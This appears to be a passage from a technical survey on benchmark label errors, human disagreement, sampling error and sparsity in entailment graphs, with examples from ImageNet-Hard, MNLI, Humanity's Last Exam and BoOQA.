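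AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that earlier models answered wrongly, is another exception. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators gave it. He expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2, an ordinary set of such questions, but found fewer (10.5% compared with 19.2%). AdVQA's makers had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, and Guo suggested this as the reason. He did so only after seeing the result, but the explanation fits with ImageNet-A. A careful human check after filtering, which ANLI's makers also included, may undo much of the damage. BoOQA's labels come from a program, so filtering it against a strong model without such a check would be risky.

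On other collections, the curve can underestimate the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photos collected in the same way as ImageNet. Of its images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 67% had a wrong label, while the curve predicted 46%. In the photo set CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, but one of the strictest filters kept 13 images, of which seven were mislabelled. The best classifiers get nearly all the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images right, so few of those are left for a strict filter to keep.

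### Correcting ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and the answer key has no correct label for 32% of these, according to ReImageNet's annotations.

Guo rescored the models on this half in two ways. The lenient rule added ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but it still gives credit for the original label when that label is wrong. The strict rule accepts only classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture, and leaves out pictures with no ImageNet object. On the remaining pictures, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be chance. Strict rescoring marked as correct 26% of the answers originally marked wrong, and marked as wrong 13% of those originally marked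 correct, because the model had named an object that wasn't there.

The ranking also changed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93 between the original ranking and the strict one, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. Wrong labels can therefore make up a third of a benchmark without greatly changing the order of the models, if they affect all the models in similar ways. They matter more for finding out what the models can't do, because about half of the best model's original errors were on images for which the answer key had no correct label.

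Such a set is still hard without the bad labels. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabelling projects found to show only the labelled object. Models not used in the filtering scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444.

### A hundred labels for each inference

In language inference, it is often harder to tell whether a label is wrong, because careful readers can disagree. ChaosNLI provides 100 new human labels per item for about 1,500 items each from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI, a test in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations. When *Lost in Inference* replaced each original label with the most common of the 100 new ones, 32% of the labels changed for MNLI, 25% for SNLI and 11% for αNLI.

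These rates probably don't apply to the full datasets, because the MNLI and SNLI items in ChaosNLI seem to be much harder than average. Even Llama 3.1 405B scored below 70% on them with either set of labels. The table shows how changing the labels affected the six models.

| Model | MNLI, original labels (%) | MNLI, majority labels (%) | SNLI, original labels (%) | SNLI, majority labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
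| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |

With the new labels, the three strongest models gained between 6 and 10 points on MNLI, while the others changed by about 3 points at most. The original labels had therefore understated the difference between strong and weak models. On SNLI the effect was small and mixed, although a quarter of the labels had changed. New labels can lower scores as well as raise them, as they did on ImageNet-Hard.

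The researchers also read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong. They found some ambiguity about the right label in every one.

### Errors and real disagreement

A label in the answer key is label noise if careful readers would agree that it is wrong. If careful readers continue to disagree about the right label, researchers call the disagreement human label variation. More checking can correct label noise, but it cannot settle a question that has two reasonable answers.

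Three MNLI items from *Lost in Inference* show the range. In the first, the premise says that the listener could annex Cuba, "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. In the second, the speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. In the third, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are, with no apologies.

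| Item | Votes for entailment, neutral, contradiction | MNLI label | Answer of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 0, 31, 69 | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Liddy's campaign | 66, 32, 2 | Neutral | Entailment |
| "Sorry" | 48, 12, 40 | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The MNLI label for the campaign item looks like an error, since twice as many people chose entailment. But the 32 who chose neutral may have had a reason, because the premise compares only two campaigns and "best" could cover others. The "Sorry" item is a clear case of variation, because "sorry" is literally an apology but people also use it to mean that they will not change their minds.

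A majority vote does not reliably settle the last item. With 100 voters, the 8-vote gap between 48 and 40 has a standard error of about 9 votes, so another 100 people might well prefer contradiction. The 34-vote gap on the campaign item is nearly four standard errors, so that majority would almost certainly hold.

The model's score on these items depends on the scoring rule. Under the original labels it gets only "Sorry" right, and under the majority labels only the campaign item. If every label with at least 30 votes counted as correct, it would get all three right. If each answer were scored by the share of people who agreed with it, the model would score 31%, 66% and 40%, or 46% on average.

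Models tend to do worse where people disagree. In *Lost in Inference*, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B fell steadily as people's votes became more evenly spread, even when the majority label was counted as correct. A filter that keeps the items a model gets wrong would therefore collect disputed items as well as wrong labels. Guo found the same pattern with questions about pictures in VQA v2, where 19% of the official answers were disputed overall, compared with 66% among the questions that all six of his models failed.

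### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is especially prone to wrong labels, because its makers filtered the questions against leading models and few people can check the answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe how they collected the 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. If a contributor mistakenly submitted a wrong answer, models that answered correctly would be marked wrong, which would help the question pass the filter. Experts then reviewed the questions, but the makers did not expect them to check every solution in full.

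Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary. FutureHouse, a company, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions, revised the exam, and repeated the check on another 200. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the final answers.

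The test's makers found a disagreement rate of about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question. In several cases, one reviewer supported the official answer with a paper or concept that the others had missed. Much of the gap between the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many people check a question and whether its author can reply. FutureHouse's figure could include some correct answers, but the makers' figure relies on a process in which authors defend their own questions.

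Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models also tried each question eight times, to help find suspicious items. In-house experts made the final decision and approved 668 questions without changes.
2. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable. Models suggested corrections too, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

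The other 689 questions remain uncertain. Some need specialist knowledge that the team lacked, some depend on unstated assumptions, and the experts could not agree on others. Zhai and colleagues put questions from fields that have no firm way of checking answers in this group, so it includes many humanities questions.

More than 668 of the 2,500 original answers were right, since many of the revised questions had a fault only in the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. The size of the score changes suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had their question or answer corrected. Some of those corrections fixed notation without changing the answer.

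| Model | Original exam (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Corrected questions only, before (%) | Corrected questions only, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
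| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

(All scores are for text-only questions.)

Every model scored 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam, and the order stayed the same, but the gaps changed. Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5 points to less than 2. Wrong answers in the key had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because some confident correct answers were marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions.

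The gains may be somewhat too large, because the checkers rechecked questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the key, and correcting those can only raise the models' scores. If a model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the checkers would have had no reason to look at the question again. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained less than most of the others.

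Some corrections are open to dispute. One is to a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the checking model should accept a draft if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could still defend the original answer for a real system.

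Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 84.6%. The models in the table scored far below that limit, but for a model close to it, most of the lost marks would come from errors in the key. The makers plan to replace the original exam with a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, when models reach this point.

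### What the remedies cost and leave out

There are four main ways to deal with bad or disputed labels:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts settle each item | Many hours of specialist work | Items that experts can't settle, and reasonable minority answers |
| Accept several answers | Little, once several people have labelled each item | How widely people support each answer; a guess is also more likely to be right |
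| Score against the distribution of human labels | Dozens of labels per item | The difference between a considered minority view and carelessness |
| Audit before release | Little if a program or model does most of the work | Errors the audit misses, and disagreements it can't resolve |

Expert adjudication suits questions with one right answer. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) checked a test of word meanings, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverside or an institution. To limit the experts' work, they used models to find suspicious items. Three lexicographers then judged each of these items separately, and at least two had to agree. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items from a test that other researchers had already corrected once. The best models now score about 95%, and the top three model families are too close to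 rank.

The lexicographers agreed only moderately on these hard items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging closely related meanings raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy, so much of the disagreement came from a dictionary that draws finer distinctions than experts can reliably apply. Philippov and colleagues kept a single answer per item but published every lexicographer's choice, so others can score the test differently.

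If experts check only the labels that a model flags, they can miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators, working for about two years, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages in a set of scanned documents. A standard automatic method found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the errors were so common and consistent that models trained on the data had learned them. A filter that keeps the items such models get wrong would collect fewer of these errors, but models would score higher on the benchmark by repeating them.

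Accepting several answers is fairer to a model that gives a reasonable minority answer. But if a three-label inference test accepts two labels for an item, a random guess has a 67% chance of being right. The lenient score on ImageNet-Hard also shows that adding answers without removing wrong ones can inflate accuracy.

Scoring against the human distribution keeps the information that a single label discards. *Lost in Inference* compares the probabilities a model gives the labels with the shares of people who chose them, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

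JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. On the "Sorry" item, a model that assigns all its probability to contradiction has a divergence of 0.40. One that divides its probability equally between entailment and contradiction has a divergence of 0.06, although it doesn't favour either label.

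Larger models came closer to the human distributions, but they were still much further from them than one group of people is from another. This kind of score also has practical limits, since ChaosNLI needed about 450,000 human judgements and evaluators can't always see a model's probabilities. It makes little sense for mathematics questions, where a model shouldn't consider a wrong answer likely just because people choose it.

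Auditing before release costs the least, and it can prevent problems that later users are unlikely to fix. Guo suggests that benchmark makers first run their filter on a collection that people have already relabelled and report the error rate among the items it keeps. He also plans to release a tool that estimates this rate from the share of items kept. The estimate can be badly wrong on a new collection, as it was for ImageNet-V2, and it doesn't identify the bad items, so he recommends checking a random sample of the items kept.

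Language models can do some of the checking. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring program in tests for AI agents. In one task, the instructions required SMILES codes, which describe molecules in text, but the scoring program checked for drug names. That benchmark's developers confirmed this and 11 other faults, all of which had survived several rounds of human review.

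Five models checked 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15 and found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified independently. The study doesn't measure how many of the models' other reports were false alarms, so people still have to review them. Models were much less useful for checking ImageNet-A. When Guo counted an image as mislabelled only if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged it, this method caught just 7% of the errors that his human annotator had found.

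## Sparsity: small samples and missing coverage

Deleting items from a test, or having experts write them one at a time, leaves fewer items, so chance has more influence on the scores. Researchers call this sparsity. They also use the word for gaps in the methods under test. For example, an entailment graph can't be used to judge a predicate that never occurred in the text it was learned from. Adding test items makes the scores more reliable but doesn't fill the gaps in a graph.

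### How far a score can move by chance

If a test's n items are a random sample of all the items it could have contained, and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, a model's score lies within two standard errors of what it would get on an unlimited number of such items. The best base models in *Lost in Inference* reached about 70% on round 3 of ANLI, which has 1,200 test items. At 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,200), or 1.3 points, so the margin is about 2.6 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

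Pruning VSI-Bench had the opposite effect. The scores below are for the fine-tuned video model that Brown and colleagues tested.

| | Questions | Score with video | Standard error | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 5,130 | 57.1 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 48.7 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |

These margins are approximate. Just over half the original questions have numerical answers and are marked with partial credit. Their scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores, so the formula overstates their error. But many questions are about the same scene, and a model that misreads the scene may get several of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the error from groups of related questions in such cases. On popular benchmarks, this clustered standard error can be more than three times the simple one, and tripling the error is equivalent to having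 a ninth as many questions.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because the items on which they agree cancel out. Suppose they score 70% and 67% on 1,200 items. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 1.9 points and could easily be chance. But if we know that only the better model was right on 90 items and only the other on 54, the standard error is √(90 + 54 − 36²/1,200) / 1,200, or 1.0 point, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Published tables of total scores don't include these item counts. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

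### Uneven losses

A total can hide much larger errors for particular kinds of question. The filters for VSI-Bench removed 54% of the questions overall, but the share varied from 2.3% to 85.7%:

| Question type | Before | After | Removed (%) | Margin after pruning, for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3 | ±6.7 |
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7 | ±13.3 |
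| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9 | ±9.1 |
| Route planning | 194 | 114 | 41.2 | ±9.2 |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0 | ±5.2 |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6 | ±6.9 |

The 54 medium questions left are too few to distinguish a model that scores 50% on them from one that scores 60%. The share of relative-direction questions that are easy also rose from 22% to 55%, so the average for that skill now mostly reflects its easiest form.

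Weighting the three levels by their shares of the original set would restore the balance but make the score even less precise. The 54 medium questions would count for 39% of the relative-direction score, and the 382 remaining questions would be about as informative as 231 evenly distributed ones. The medium questions the filter kept may also differ from those it removed.

Pruning all types equally seems to have been only slightly less effective in this case. Brown and colleagues' algorithm widened the gap between scores with and without video almost as much when it deleted the same fraction of every type as when it used the uneven quotas of the hand-written filters.

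### How an entailment graph is learned and queried

Entailment graphs have gaps because they record only what their makers could extract from a finite collection of text. Hosseini, Chambers and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Typed Entailment Graphs with Global Soft Constraints*, built theirs from 550,000 news articles as follows:

1. Run a parser over the articles and extract every relation between two participants. This produced 29 million relations.
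2. Give each participant a type, such as person or company, and build a separate graph for each pair of types. Running a company and running a piece of software then have different entailments.
3. Discard predicates that occur with fewer than three pairs of participants, and pairs that occur with fewer than three predicates. This left 101,000 predicates.
4. List the pairs that occur with each predicate, and weight each pair by how strongly it is associated with that predicate.
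5. Compare the lists and give each possible entailment a score between 0 and 1.

The BInc graph takes its name from its score, balanced inclusion, which combines a directional measure with a symmetric one:

BInc(p → q) = √( coverage of p by q × similarity of p and q )

Suppose "buy" occurs with 100 pairs of companies, "own" occurs with 300, and 80 pairs occur with both. If all pairs have equal weight, "own" covers 80% of the pairs for "buy", and "buy" covers 27% of the pairs for "own". The similarity is 2 × 80 / (100 + 300), or 0.4, in both directions. This gives a score of 0.57 for "buy, therefore own" and 0.33 for the reverse.

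The program then answers a question by looking up a number. In an example from *Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering*, the question is whether YouTube was sold to Google, and the evidence from the news is that Google bought YouTube. The program looks up the link from "buy" to "sell to", with the participants in reverse order, and uses the link's weight as the confidence in "yes". If it finds no link from any of the evidence, the confidence is 0.

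A link can be missing because the two predicates never occurred with the same participants, or because one of them is not in the graph at all. The graph contained the predicate for only 64.1% of the two-participant questions in the forerunner of BoOQA. Hosseini and colleagues examined 100 entailments that their graph had missed on LevyHolt and attributed 93 of the misses to sparsity. For example, the graph missed that a city at the foot of mountains is near mountains.

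Collecting more text has limited benefit. A few predicates are very common and a great many are rare, so each additional article mostly repeats predicates the graph already has. Hosseini and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that sparsity would persist however large the collection became.

### Why only the strongest links are reliable

The error in a link's weight, like the error in a test score, grows as the sample shrinks. If a predicate occurs with 300 pairs and another predicate covers two thirds of them, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points. If it occurs with only three pairs and the other covers two, the standard error is 27 points. The symmetric half of BInc lowers the scores of rare predicates, but many weak links still rest on coincidence. Of 100 false entailments that Hosseini and colleagues examined, 57 came from accidental correlations and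 another 31 from simplifying the text, such as treating "may be relieved by" as "relieve".

*Multivalent Entailment Graphs for Question Answering* gives figures for how quickly reliability falls. It removes questions whose predicates are missing from the graph and reports how often each method's most confident "yes" answers were right:

| Method | Top 802 answers (%) | Top 2,000 answers (%) | Answers 803 to 2,000 (%) |
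|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 100.0 | 88.8 | 81 |
| Similarity of RoBERTa encodings | 91.5 | 85.1 | 81 |
| Similarity of BERT encodings | 92.0 | 82.9 | 77 |

The last column follows from the other two. After the first 802 answers, the graph was no more accurate than RoBERTa, so its whole advantage came from its strongest links. The first column understates that advantage, because 597 questions had an exact match in the news, which any of the methods should find. If every method ranked those questions first, the graph was right on all 205 of the other answers in the first 802, and BERT was right on about 141.

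The same pattern appears in BoOQA, even with the difficult questions left in. According to *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, the graphs' precision starts high but soon falls below 60% as recall grows. That is well above the 37% expected from guessing, but too low for a system that has to answer questions reliably.

### Adding links and predicates

The simplest remedy is to match predicates less strictly. A graph records the grammatical role of each participant, so the same words can have several entries. The BoOQA paper uses fuzzy matching, which ignores these roles. This raised the CNCE graph's maximum recall from 64.1% to 91.4% but made the strongest links less precise, presumably because the same words can mean something different when the roles change.

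Other methods infer missing links from existing ones. Hosseini and colleagues share evidence between graphs for different types. For example, if an agency triggering an event entails the agency causing it, then a virus triggering a disease probably entails the virus causing it. Their method also favours giving paraphrases the same links. On LevyHolt, the area under the part of the precision-recall curve above 50% precision rose from 0.076 to 0.165. *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2022) introduced EGT2, which uses chains of entailments. If a entails b with a score of 0.9 and b entails c with a score of 0.8, then a should entail c with a score of at least about 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Neither method helps when a predicate is missing from the graph.

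*Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* replaces a predicate missing from an entailment graph with similar ones that the graph contains. If a news article reports that Arsenal obliterated Man United and the graph has no entry for "obliterate", the method may use RoBERTa's encodings to find "beat" instead. The graph links "beat" to "play", so the program infers that the teams played. The inference is valid if the substitute is broader than the original, as "beat" is here, since obliterating a team entails beating it. The nearest neighbours in RoBERTa's encodings tend to be broader because common words cluster together and are usually less specific.

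For a missing hypothesis, the substitute has to be narrower. If "shop for" is missing, showing that someone paid for an item is enough, because paying for it entails shopping for it. A broader substitute would prove too little. The same preference for common words that helps with premises therefore does damage here:

| Normalised AUC | ANT, directional items | LevyHolt, directional items | Variant of BoOQA |
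|---|---|---|---|
| CNCE graph alone | 15.4 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| With substitutes for missing premises | 25.9 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| With substitutes for missing hypotheses | 9.9 | 8.3 | 20.6 |

Substituting premises raised maximum recall by 25.1 points on ANT, to 74.3%, and by 16.3 points on LevyHolt, to 62.7%. Average precision rose slightly on both. With substituted hypotheses, the least confident answers on ANT were no better than guessing. A check with WordNet supports the explanation, because broader words helped as premises and hurt as hypotheses. However, the neighbours are not always broader. Those for "rebuke" included "remind", which rebuking someone doesn't entail.

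The gain on news was only half a point. Only 1.5% of questions with at least 15 pieces of evidence had no evidence whose predicate was in the graph, compared with 32.7% of questions with fewer than five. Substitutes helped only where evidence was scarce. BoOQA uses participants that the news covered heavily, so it probably understates how much missing premises matter in ordinary use.

A more ambitious method uses a language model to generate the missing predicates. *From the One, Judge of the Whole* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2023) starts from the predicates in LevyHolt's development set. One model completes sentences such as "Government A is elected in Time B, which entails that…", and the method keeps a new predicate only if at least two existing ones led to it. A second model selects pairs in which one predicate is likely to entail the other. It represents predicates as spheres and treats p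 as entailing q to the extent that q's sphere encloses p's, so p can entail q without q entailing p. A third model scores the selected pairs.

The resulting graph had a link for 6,873 of LevyHolt's 12,921 test pairs, compared with 875 for EGT2. With links added by transitivity, its raw area under the curve on the directional items was 0.636, only slightly above EGT2's 0.626. On the SherLIiC dataset it scored 0.184, well below EGT2's 0.391. The method covers few predicates beyond the kinds it starts from. It also lacks the graphs' main protection against artefacts, because its models train on labelled LevyHolt items. Its gains on LevyHolt could come partly from clues that the training and test items share, so a test on BoOQA would be more informative.

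### A small checked set or a large automatic one

More items reduce sampling error but not errors in the answer key. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 82%. One test has 1,000 carefully checked items. The other has 58,528, as many as BoOQA's English test set, but 10% of its labels are wrong at random. (BoOQA's real error rate is unknown.) With two possible answers, a model with accuracy a scores 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) on the larger test:

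| | 1,000 items, no wrong labels | 58,528 items, 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a true accuracy of 80% | 80.0 ± 2.5 | 74.0 ± 0.4 |
| Model with a true accuracy of 82% | 82.0 ± 2.4 | 75.6 ± 0.3 |

The large test understates both models' scores by about 6 points but clearly shows which model is better. The small test gives each model the right score on average but often doesn't show which is better. A large automatic set is therefore better for ranking similar models, or for studying rare kinds of item that a small set would barely include. A small checked set is better for measuring how good a model is, especially near a perfect score, and for reading individual mistakes.

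This reasoning assumes that wrong labels affect both models equally. They may not on BoOQA, and adding items made in the same way won't correct a distorted ranking. BoOQA is also less informative than its size suggests, because its true and false statements come in groups that share the same evidence. ANT compromises by using a program to turn experts' judgements into thousands of questions, so one mistaken judgement can affect many items.

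Size alone doesn't settle which of two conflicting tests to believe. The BoOQA paper suggests two reasons for EGT2's higher rank on LevyHolt's directional subset. The test may be too small to give stable results, or EGT2 may have learned clues from MNLI. The second is more plausible, because the subset has 1,784 items and EGT2's raw area there is 7.4 points above CNCE's. Even if each item and its reverse count as one, the difference between two accuracies would have a standard error of only about 2.4 points. Areas under a curve behave somewhat differently, but chance seems an unlikely explanation.

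Checking a small sample can reveal serious labelling errors in a large set. Hosseini and colleagues report that Holt checked 150 pairs that an earlier version of LevyHolt labelled as entailments. In 33% of them, the entailment held only in the opposite direction, and in another 15% it held in neither. The margin of error on the 33% is about 7.5 points, small enough to show that the labels needed redoing. Smaller samples support weaker conclusions. BoOQA's makers found 87 of 100 false English statements well formed, but the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so the true share could be below the 85% that the paper says readers can expect.

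Checking the labels of 400 of BoOQA's false statements would measure an error rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. This would require reading at least 15 articles for each pair of participants, or about 6,000 articles if no two statements shared a pair. Writing a test of BoOQA's size by hand would take far longer. Gardner and colleagues estimate a rate of 1,000 items a week for contrast sets, and at that rate one expert would need more than a year.
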